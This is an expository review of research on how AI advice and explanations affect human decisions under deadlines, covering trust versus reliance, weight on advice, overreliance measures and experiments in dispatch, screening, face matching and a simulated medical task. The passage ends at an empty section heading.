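# Judging AI advice by decision quality under time pressure

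## What trust, reliance and decision quality measure

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at two Swedish dispatch centres. In the trial, a dispatcher might have one free ambulance and two waiting patients. Nurses have spoken to both callers and judged that neither patient needs an ambulance with lights and sirens. When the dispatcher presses a button, a marker appears beside the patient to whom a statistical model gives the higher risk score. The marker is red if the model's confidence is high and orange if it is low, and clicking on it shows more about the assessment. The dispatcher then consults the nurses and chooses which patient to send the ambulance to.

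AI advice is a recommendation, risk score or alert that a computer system gives to a person who makes the final decision. An explanation is any information about why the system gave that advice. Emergency doctors, pilots, air traffic controllers and control-room operators often have only minutes or seconds to act on such advice. The question is whether the advice and its explanation improve their decisions when time is short, or only make them more confident.

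Confidence and accuracy can come apart even without a clock. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to infer a missing panel. Participants chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could change their minds each time. Accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% once they had the AI's answer and stood at 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then up to 3.81. So the AI's answer made people more accurate and no more confident, and the explanation did the reverse. Anyone who had looked only at the confidence ratings would have credited the wrong part of the system. (Explanations aren't always idle: when the same researchers ran a separate study with verbal logic questions, people who got an AI-written explanation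 scored 72.5%, against 48.5% for people who got the answer alone.)

### Attitude, behaviour and outcome

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still draws on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, in which the person accepts the advice, rejects it or moves part of the way towards it. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the automation shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. For example, an operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but not have time to engage it.

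Some studies measure only whether people intend to rely on a system, not whether they actually do. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures *intended reliance*, which is people's stated willingness to rely on a system in later tasks. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance where time constraints, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. For example, a control room operator with four alarms sounding may follow an aid they half distrust because they don't have time to check it.

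Time pressure and workload are different conditions in that control room. Time pressure is a time limit shorter than the person would otherwise take to decide, so a thirty-second limit puts no pressure on a decision that normally takes ten seconds. Workload is the total demand of a person's current tasks, which researchers measure with ratings, performance on a second task or bodily signals. Either can occur without the other, as when a dispatcher has six calls to handle but plenty of time, or only one call but too little time to decide.

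Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition of overreliance, counting only cases in which the person first decided correctly and then switched to wrong advice. This identifies the cases in which the advice caused the mistake. But it requires the person to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and it can't detect overreliance when that first answer and the advice agree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which asked for a first answer in this way. A dispatcher with an ambulance standing idle will rarely stop to record a first answer. The wider definition therefore suits work against a deadline better, although it sometimes counts as overreliance a mistake the person would have made anyway.

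Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for information. It concerns how a person reaches a decision, which may still be right. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had airline pilots divert aircraft using a NASA planning tool. They logged separately whether each pilot took the recommended diversion and whether the pilot opened the weather reports and approach charts behind it. A pilot who accepts a good diversion without opening either has made no error, but would have had trouble catching a bad one.

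Decision quality is how good the final decisions are, judged by a standard independent of the advice. In the Swedish trial, the test was whether the ambulance went to the patient with the worse vital signs, which the crew measured on arrival and the model had not been trained to predict. Decision quality also depends on speed when delay does harm. Schoeffer and colleagues leave efficiency out of their definition, which is reasonable for a loan application but much less so for a deteriorating patient.

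Designers of most of these systems hope for complementarity, in which a person and an aid together decide better than either would alone. Schoeffer and colleagues' definition requires only that the pair decide better than the aid. A pair can meet that definition even when the person would do better without the aid, as when a doctor alone is right 90% of the time, the aid alone 80%, and the two together 88%.

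### Weight on advice

Many decisions are estimates, such as a dose or an arrival time, and there people can take advice by degrees. The usual measure is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives an example with flight distances. Someone first guesses that Paris and Amsterdam are 400 km apart, receives the advice "500 km" and settles on 450. They moved 50 km towards advice that was 100 km away from their first guess, so the weight is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. Researchers usually cap the few values above 1, which occur when someone moves past the advice. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight can't be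 calculated. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, which used the measure with clinicians' estimates of two-week survival, therefore dropped such cases.

People typically move less than halfway. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average people moved 32% of the way towards advice from sources whose description suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for descriptions that suggested high quality. So people do respond to what they hear about an adviser. They also respond to how it performs, perhaps with a lag: in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, participants gave a machine's recommendations less weight when the recommendations got worse, and did not go all the way back once the old accuracy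 returned. (Their own first judgements had improved by then, which might account for some of the gap.)

None of this shows whether moving toward the advice improved the estimate. If the true distance in the flight example were 480 km, the shift from 400 to 450 km would cut the error from 80 km to 30 km. If it were 410 km, the same shift, with the same weight of 0.5, would raise the error from 10 km to 40 km.

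### Three operators and one aid

The same problem arises with yes-or-no advice. In an invented example, an aid gives recommendations in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Each case has two possible answers, so an operator who rejects the aid's advice is right exactly when the aid is wrong. Three operators work through the same 100 cases.

| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | Total accepted | Right decisions |
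|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| B | 76 | 12 | 84 | 88 |
| C | 64 | 12 | 72 | 76 |

Ranked by decision quality, the order is B, A, C. Ranked by acceptance rate, it is A, B, C, or C, B, A if more scepticism counts as better. Ranking them by how close their acceptance rates are to the aid's actual accuracy of 80% correctly puts B first, at 84%, but it puts C, who is 8 points off, ahead of A, who is 20 points off, even though C makes the most mistakes of the three.

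Trust ratings measure decision quality no better than acceptance does. If the operators' ratings follow their behaviour, A reports the most trust and C the least, the same order as for acceptance. If all three are instead asked how often the aid is right, and all correctly answer "about 80 times in 100", their ratings tie while their scores are still 80, 88 and 76.

Real trust ratings can be about as uninformative. In the verbal logic study by Cohen and colleagues, people with AI-written explanations were 72.5% accurate, compared with 47.0% for people who saw the AI's probabilities for each answer. Their average trust ratings were 4.45 and 4.00 out of 5, respectively, and trust did not differ significantly across the formats. With 20 people per group, that is weak evidence of no difference, but it suggests that trust ratings are a poor way to find the better display. Lee and See cite an odder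 result from an experiment published in 1993 by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. In one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while people who scored low caught 18.7%.

Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how much accuracy can vary at a given acceptance rate. For an aid that is right 80% of the time, their formula implies that someone who accepts 84 recommendations, as B does, could make between 64 and 96 right decisions. Someone who accepts 72, as C does, could make between 52 and 92. Only A's result follows from the acceptance rate, because a person who accepts everything gets the aid's own score. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) finds an even wider range when an aid is right two thirds of the time and a person follows it two thirds of the time.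 Their joint accuracy could be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

The overrides determine the score. The number of right decisions equals the aid's 80, plus the wrong recommendations the operator corrects, minus the right ones the operator wrongly overrides. B corrects 12 and wrongly overrides 4, for a total of 88, which is 8 more than the aid. C also corrects 12 but wrongly overrides 16, for a total of 76, which is 4 fewer than the aid.

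Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, can be used to measure B's advantage over C. Here, wrong advice is the signal and an override is the response. Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong advice from right advice, and response bias is how ready they are to override regardless of the case. B and C both catch 60% of the wrong recommendations, but B rejects only 5% of the right ones, while C rejects 20%. The standard index of sensitivity, d′, is the distance between these two rates after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. It is about 1.9 for B and 1.1 for C. C is also more ready to override than B. A never overrides, so A shows no sensitivity and the most extreme possible bias against overriding.

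Yet A outscores C. When an aid is right four times in five, someone who can't tell good advice from bad loses nothing by following all of it, but someone moderately good at spotting errors can easily do harm by overriding the aid too often. Ranking people by sensitivity alone would therefore also put A and C in the wrong order. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this separation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task, and divide the shortfall into a part due to following the aid too often or too seldom and a part due to failing to tell the cases apart.

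Counting right decisions also gives every mistake the same weight. A makes 20 mistakes, all by accepting wrong advice. C makes 8 of that kind and 16 by rejecting right advice. If accepting wrong advice does over a third more harm than rejecting right advice, C is a better operator than A. B is better than C however harmful each kind of mistake is, and worse than A only if accepting wrong advice does less than a third as much harm as rejecting right advice.

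### Why researchers ask about trust

Many studies had good reasons to measure trust, even though it is a poor guide to decision quality. Lee and See were thinking of accidents like the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Both look like problems of attitude, because the crew trusted automation too much and the mill operators trusted it too little. Overtrust leads to misuse and distrust leads to disuse, so Lee and See proposed calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do.

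They also argued that trust should matter more as machines get more complicated, because nobody can fully understand a complex system while working with it and procedures don't cover every situation. Trust substitutes for that understanding. Still, in their words, it "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and they thought a correct overall level of trust wasn't enough. Trust should also have what they call temporal specificity, meaning that it rises and falls with the automation's capability from moment to moment. That is close to what separates B from A. A questionnaire at the end of a session can't detect these changes, so part of the problem is the measure rather than the concept.

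Questionnaires are easy to run, though, and need no record of the right answer, which in live work may take days to establish or never emerge. Sadler and colleagues gave their pilots seven statements to rate, including "when the task was hard I felt like I could depend on" the planning tool. They treated higher trust and more frequent agreement as signs that the tool's explanations were working. Agreement was a fair proxy for a good choice in their scenarios, because the tool always recommended the best option its algorithm could find, but it would not be in a service where the tool is sometimes wrong. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that trust and confidence ratings do not show whether people rely on advice appropriately, and that rates of agreement and switching do not either, because they do not account for whether the advice was correct.

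Trust still helps predict whether people will use a tool at all. Sadler and colleagues worry that operators who distrust the planner won't use it in an emergency, when they most need help. Spangler and colleagues judged their own tool by where the ambulance went, but they also want to know how to build dispatchers' trust so that they follow it more. Whether more trust improves decisions depends on the operator. Persuading operator C to accept every recommendation would raise C's score from 76 to 80, but doing the same with operator B would lead to eight fewer right decisions in every hundred.

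## Why a deadline may cancel the benefit of an explanation

In the invented example, Operator B beat the aid by catching more than half of its mistakes. Catching a mistake takes time because B has to look at something other than the recommendation, such as the patient's readings or the weather report. An explanation might shorten that search by pointing B to the right reading, or it might use up the few seconds B had to look. Theories about how people use advice make different predictions about which will happen, and therefore about how a deadline affects the value of an explanation.

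### Explanations as a cheaper way to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose, perhaps without noticing, between doing a task themselves, verifying the AI's answer and simply accepting it. The first two take time and mental effort, while accepting takes almost none. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes verifying much quicker or easier. They think this is why so many earlier experiments found no benefit. In one, people estimated the calories in a photo of a meal, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Adding up the list took about as much effort as guessing from the photo.

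One study tested AI explanations with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time named one of them. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. On small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the path as without it, although the researchers had expected the path to help on medium mazes. On large mazes (50 by 50), the path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") did no better than no explanation at any size.

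Two results suggest that people can avoid overreliance when doing so is easy or worthwhile. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, participants never accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people took part. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze than when they earned one cent. None of these people had a deadline, so the path probably helped mainly by saving effort.

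*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar argument, with less psychology, that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The paper compares the maze to computational problems that take very long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. Most explanations don't make an answer quick to check. They usually list the factors that weighed most in the AI's prediction. Even if the list is accurate, a doctor who learns that a model gave a lot of weight to heart rate still doesn't know whether the patient is deteriorating.

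Even an explanation that is easy to check, such as a path drawn through a maze, may be little help under a deadline. If the path crosses a wall, the person can see that the AI's route is wrong but may still have to find the right exit. Seeing the mistake might take three seconds and finding the exit another thirty, which the deadline may not allow.

### A worked example

Suppose an aid gives yes-or-no advice and is right 80% of the time. A person who checks the advice catches 60% of its errors and gives the opposite answer, which is correct. Checking therefore raises accuracy to 80% + (60% × 20%) = 92%. A check takes 15 seconds without an explanation and 8 seconds with one.

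| Deadline | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 92% | 92% |
| 12 seconds | 80% | 92% |
| 5 seconds | 80% | 80% |

With 25 seconds, a person has time to check the advice with or without the explanation, so the explanation saves seven seconds but doesn't prevent any errors. With 12 seconds, they have time to check it only if they have the explanation. With 5 seconds, they can't check it either way and have to accept it. Researchers who tested only the 5- and 25-second deadlines would conclude that the explanation was useless, while those who tested only the 12-second deadline would conclude that it was very effective.

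The example assumes that people check the advice whenever they have time, accept it whenever they don't, and gain nothing from an unfinished check. It also assumes that the explanation makes the check faster without making it better or worse, and that the eight seconds include reading the explanation. Finally, it assumes that acting after 24 seconds is as good as acting after two, and that checking never leads anyone to reject correct advice.

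That last assumption is generous. If a check leads the person to reject a share *r* of the right advice, then

accuracy after checking = 0.80 × (1 − *r*) + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92 − 0.80*r*

so checking is worse than accepting everything once *r* is above 15%. With a 12-second deadline, the explanation would raise the accuracy of someone like operator B, who rejected 5% of right advice, from 80% to 88%. For someone like C, who rejected 20%, it would lower accuracy from 80% to 76%, because it would give them time to do harm.

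Check times also vary from case to case, so the gain is 12 points multiplied by the increase in the share of checks that people finish in time when they have the explanation. For example, if people finish 90% of checks within a 12-second deadline with the explanation and 30% without it, the gain is 7.2 points. The explanation still helps most at middling deadlines, but the gain rises and falls more gradually than in the table.

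The least realistic assumption is probably that people check whenever they can. Participants in the maze experiments had as long as they liked and still accepted wrong answers. Suppose that, with 25 seconds available, people do only half of the checks when each takes 15 seconds without the explanation, but all of them when each takes 8 seconds with it. Accuracy is then 86% without the explanation and 92% with it, so the explanation helps at 25 seconds as well as at 12. For these people, an explanation is useful even when there is plenty of time, and a deadline shorter than eight seconds cancels the benefit.

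### Anchoring and narrowed attention

Anchoring suggests that an unused explanation can do harm, though the example treats it as harmless. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes how people estimating a quantity often start from a number in front of them and adjust away from it, usually not far enough. If adjusting takes time, a deadline may stop them even earlier.

When a deadline cuts short people's adjustments, it can increase or reduce their reliance on advice, depending on whether they start from the advice or from their own estimate. Say an aid predicts that an ambulance will arrive in 10 minutes. A dispatcher who sees this first, and knows that a bridge is closed, might settle on 16 minutes given enough time. If she has to stop halfway, she says 13, which is closer to the aid's prediction. Another dispatcher guesses 16 before seeing the prediction and would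 come down to 12 given enough time. If he has to stop halfway, he says 14, which is further from the prediction. Laboratory studies usually ask for a first answer before showing the advice, but operators in live services often see the advice first, so a deadline's effect in the laboratory may not match its effect in practice.

Fok and Weld note that explanations can increase anchoring when people see them before forming their own view. If so, an explanation that people have no time to check could still make them more likely to accept the advice. This would improve decisions when the advice is right and worsen them when it is wrong, whereas the account based on the effort of checking predicts no effect.

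Stress might matter separately from the number of seconds available. In *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, Easterbrook (1959) argued that emotionally aroused people use fewer cues and drop the peripheral ones first. This can improve performance if the dropped cues were distractions. Whether a stressed person reads an explanation probably depends on where it appears on the screen. A stressed dispatcher using the Swedish tool might see the coloured marker and never click for the details, so the explanation could neither help nor mislead. If a designer put the explanation in the middle of the screen, the dispatcher might stop reading the patient's record instead.

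On this account, a dispatcher with a distressed caller and a full minute to decide could ignore an explanation that a calm colleague would use in ten seconds. A laboratory task with a short time limit and nothing at stake wouldn't reveal this effect.

### What to do, why, and what happens next

Human-factors researchers define transparency as how much of an aid's reasoning, state and expected results the operator can see. Chen and colleagues' model of transparency, which Sadler and colleagues summarise in their study of airline pilots, builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness. In that theory, a person notices the elements of a situation, works out what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. By analogy, an aid can show what it is doing or proposing (level 1), why (level 2) and what the operator should expect to happen (level 3).

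In Endsley's theory, a person needs all three levels for the best awareness. Chen and colleagues treat the levels as different kinds of information that an operator may need in some situations but not in others. When time is short, the proposal and the expected outcome may be enough. Taking in the reasons may even do harm by delaying the decision. This is only a possibility, and the model includes no threshold for how long a delay is too long.

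The NASA diversion planner roughly illustrates each level. The recommended runway is level 1. A statement that the aircraft has a 55% chance of landing on the first attempt fits level 3. The explanation of that figure, which covers the weather and the approach, is level 2 and is likely to take the longest to read.

In the worked example, delay does no harm, so reading the reasons never hurts. Suppose instead that each second of delay does as much harm as 1.5 extra wrong decisions in every hundred. The eight-second check then does as much harm as 8 × 1.5 = 12 extra wrong decisions per hundred, which cancels out the 12 it prevents. If delay is any more harmful than that, a person should accept the advice at once. With a five-second deadline, a person who starts reading the reasons and runs out of time has lost five seconds without any benefit.

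However, a pilot who sees only a 55% chance of landing, without the reasons, can tell that the diversion is risky but not whether the planner has the right weather. If Fok and Weld are right, a designer who removes level 2 to save time may be removing the only information the pilot could use to catch a mistake. In the model, a deadline may cancel the benefit of an explanation, but this applies best to reasons that are slow to check. A reason like the maze path, where one glance can be enough to reveal an error, might be worth keeping even in an emergency.

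### Explanations when there is no deadline

Even without a deadline, explanations have a mixed record. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI usually did better than people working without one, but worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

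Fok and Weld suggest that the record is mixed because only some explanations let people verify the AI's answer. They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation did this. In the five cases where it did, the person and AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, the pair either didn't outperform both or did so just as well when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. This split may be too clean, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

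*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five, such as physician or surgeon. An AI suggested an answer, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that had influenced it most. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without the AI. Highlights reduced overreliance on the AI when biographies were easy, but this benefit shrank as difficulty rose. On the hardest biographies, people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong answers than people without them.

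This looks like the opposite of the maze result, where explanations helped only on the hardest puzzles, but the two tasks are hard for different reasons. A hard maze is big, but it has one clear solution, and a highlighted path makes that solution easy to check. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one, but it fits two professions about equally well, and highlighting the word "patients" doesn't show whether someone is a physician or a surgeon. Zhang and colleagues point out that medical images are hard in the same way as these biographies. Many emergency decisions are too. For example, a dispatcher with two similar patients has little to read and no obvious answer.

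The results for the easy biographies are harder to explain if highlights help by reducing the effort of checking the AI's advice. People could have classified these biographies without help, so the highlights should have saved them almost no effort, just as the path saved almost none on small mazes. Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect there. They suggest that people who already know the answer can use the highlights to see where the AI went wrong, which fits Fok and Weld's theory better than a theory about saving effort. The evidence isn't strong, however, because the pattern was statistically significant for agreement with wrong advice (p = .039) but not for accuracy (p = .118).

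Explanations can also persuade people without helping them check anything. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 proposals for a global health competition. The evaluators screened some proposals without help and others with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject, either with or without a written rationale. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. On objective criteria the rationale made no significant difference, perhaps because evaluators could look up the facts themselves.

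Following the advice more often did not improve the decisions. In a conference version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), evaluators with either kind of AI advice did better than those without any, but adding rationales did not improve decisions further. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in a newer version, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. People who read the rationales made fewer correct overrides and rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel wanted to advance.

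Decisions were judged against the panel's opinion, which is independent of GPT-4 but is still an opinion. The rationales were useful to some evaluators. Clicking around takes time, but evaluators who did more of it when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule the recommendation, especially if they had a rationale. Perhaps they used the rationale as a list of things to check, though they may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

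A numerical estimate of how likely the AI is to be right is quicker to read than an explanation and may be less persuasive. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports research by Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation and 37.5% after seeing such an estimate. The differences across the four formats compared narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), so this evidence is only suggestive.

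An explanation may both help and mislead the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people an AI's advice on a price classification task, with or without an explanation. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and greater perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer switches from a right answer to wrong advice. But it was also linked to more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the outcome, which were in turn linked to more such switches. The researchers randomised only the explanation, so the links through trust and responsibility are less certain than the explanation's overall effect.

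An explanation may help people find errors in advice, but it may also make them trust the advice when it is wrong. These effects may take different amounts of time. To find an error, people have to read the explanation and compare it with the case, while a glance might be enough to make the aid seem competent. A short deadline would then prevent people from finding errors without reducing their misplaced trust, so explained advice would lead to worse decisions than unexplained advice. Testing this requires experiments that vary both the explanation and the deadline.

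## Laboratory experiments on deadlines and reliance on advice

Most laboratory experiments on deadlines vary only the time limit, not the explanations. They can still show whether people accept more advice when short of time, and whether doing so makes their decisions better or worse.

### Searching images against the clock

Human-factors researchers studied how deadlines affect reliance on automated advice long before today's AI systems existed. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more than people who had time to evaluate its recommendations. This improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. The researchers thought time pressure might be a way to stop people ignoring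 good automation.

Rice and Keller reported a similar benefit in another study that year. According to the summary in Tunstall and Rice's *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. People in a hurry tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, since someone who can spot a target unaided has less to gain from agreeing with the aid.

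In experiments in Berlin, Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage, some with help from an automated aid. Time pressure hurt the performance of people working without the aid. It also hurt those who got the aid's advice before they looked at the X-ray, but not those who got it afterward. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have.

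In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022), the same researchers had people search for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure hurt the performance of people working alone, but not of people who had a highly reliable aid. People searched less of the image when they had the aid, and also when they were short of time. Those with the aid maintained their performance because they followed it without checking it thoroughly, which is automation bias. At both levels of time pressure, the person and the aid together were worse at telling targets from non-targets than the aid alone.

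Hurried people don't always lean harder on an aid. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per bag and, for half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time. Average accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five, but the people with less time showed no sign of depending more on the aid. They had little reason to. They scored 88.3% without it and 86.3% with it. The researchers add that earlier experiments set much harsher time limits, which may have left people no choice but to depend on the aid. (The task also counted a late answer as "no threat", so some of the extra missed weapons may just have been slow answers.)

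In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested a much better aid on a task that people find hard. Their 129 participants saw pairs of photos for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. They gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again. Going by the reported averages, the system raised accuracy from about 63% to 78% when people had two seconds, and from about 68% to 80% when they had ten. So the aid helped more under time pressure, mainly because people's own answers were worse. Accepting every verdict would have given 92.3% accuracy in all three conditions.

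People followed the system mostly when they were unsure. They switched to its answer about 30% of the time if their first answer was a guess, compared with 7% if it was definite. They also became more confident after seeing the system's verdict, answering "definitely" 44% of the time instead of 34%. The added confidence had some basis, since their definite answers were right 87% of the time after the verdict and 74% before it.

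Time pressure did not significantly increase the number of wrong verdicts people accepted, but the system made only two mistakes at each time limit, too few to rule out an increase. On those mistakes, the verdict reduced people's accuracy by 44% when they had viewed the photos for two seconds and by 31% when they had viewed them for ten. People could take as long as they liked to answer, so the experiment tested brief viewing more than hurried decisions. The photos also disappeared before the verdict was shown, so nobody could check it against the faces.

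### Prescribing medicine to aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) put people under time pressure throughout the decision. Online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. One had a migraine, brain fog, thirst, bloating and vomiting. Under its rules, brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquillisers. Vitamins would also work but account for fewer of the symptoms. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for one that worked less well and 0 for a wrong one.

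The aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its average score was therefore 0.70, which the researchers call an accuracy of 70%. They measured overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants gave as their own answer. This wider definition includes advice that was only slightly bad.

Every recommendation came with an explanation that named an intermediate step, such as low blood pressure. Participants could check that step quickly, but doing so showed only that the medicine would work. To find out whether another medicine would work better, they had to go through the other rules.

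Some participants had no aid, some saw the recommendation immediately, and some saw it only after giving a first answer. A fourth group got a random mix of the three. In the timed conditions, a clock counted down 60 seconds for each alien, and people who had given a first answer got 20 seconds to reconsider it. The clock turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then kept counting into negative numbers while participants could keep working. A second clock showed how much of the shift remained.

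In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks alternately on and off. Among people who saw the recommendation immediately, overreliance was 0.51 without the clocks and 0.56 with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .13). But people who had worked a timed shift kept up the pace after the clocks disappeared, so most of the "untimed" shifts came from people still working as if they were in a hurry. This may have hidden the effect of the deadline.

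So the researchers ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked a single 20-minute shift that was either timed or untimed throughout. These are the averages for three of the groups:

| Help | Score, untimed | Score, timed | Seconds per alien, untimed | Seconds per alien, timed | Overreliance, untimed | Overreliance, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
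| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

This time the deadline clearly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice first, from 0.41 to 0.59 (p = .008). Their average score still fell by only 0.03, while the average for people without the aid fell by 0.15. The deadline therefore roughly doubled the lead of those who saw the advice first, from 0.11 to 0.23, though the size of that lead is uncertain because only about 20 people worked without the aid in each condition. Some of the bad advice that people accepted lowered their scores only slightly, since a second-best medicine still earned half marks. They probably accepted more of the good advice as well.

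The accuracy-time trade-off is how much accuracy a person gives up to save time. Without time pressure, it made little difference whether people saw the advice before or after giving a first answer. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per alien, and their scores were not significantly lower. At those speeds, they would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points, while people who answered before seeing the advice would treat about 22 and earn about 17. A dispatcher with a queue of callers is in a similar position. If only one patient is waiting, the 14 seconds matter only if the delay harms that patient. Taking the averages at face value, answering before seeing the advice prevents the equivalent of two wrong decisions per hundred, so it is worth the delay only if each second does less harm than a seventh of a wrong decision per hundred.

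The timed participants with an aid scored 0.74 and 0.76, higher than the aid's own 0.70. In the luggage, letter and face experiments, people usually did worse than the aid. The explanations might account for the difference, since they were quick to check and, according to the verification-cost account, people need easy checks. But the aid was also much easier to beat, and the rules on the screen were enough to work out the right answer. Nobody saw a recommendation without an explanation, so the study can't separate these possibilities. The researchers ask whether a recommendation alone would have done as well.

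The averages also combine groups that performed differently when Swaroop and colleagues split participants into halves by how much they overrelied on the aid. The half that overrelied less did better than both the aid and the people who worked without it, while the other half did not beat both. Part of this difference follows from how the groups were defined, because people who copy fewer wrong answers tend to score higher. But when the researchers grouped people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten, the pattern under time pressure was the same.

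They suggest that overreliance is a stable trait, although personality questionnaires did not significantly predict it. Overreliance might also reflect ability, since someone who is good at these puzzles will notice bad recommendations in both halves of the shift, whatever their attitude to AI. People who could find the mistake but don't look need a nudge to slow down, while people who can't find it need a better aid or more training.

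Some evidence supports slowing people down. Among participants who got the random mix under time pressure, the half who tended to overrely on advice scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The other half did about equally well either way and were faster when the advice came first. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, so it is better grounds for another experiment than for redesigning a dispatch centre.

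### Advice before or after a first answer

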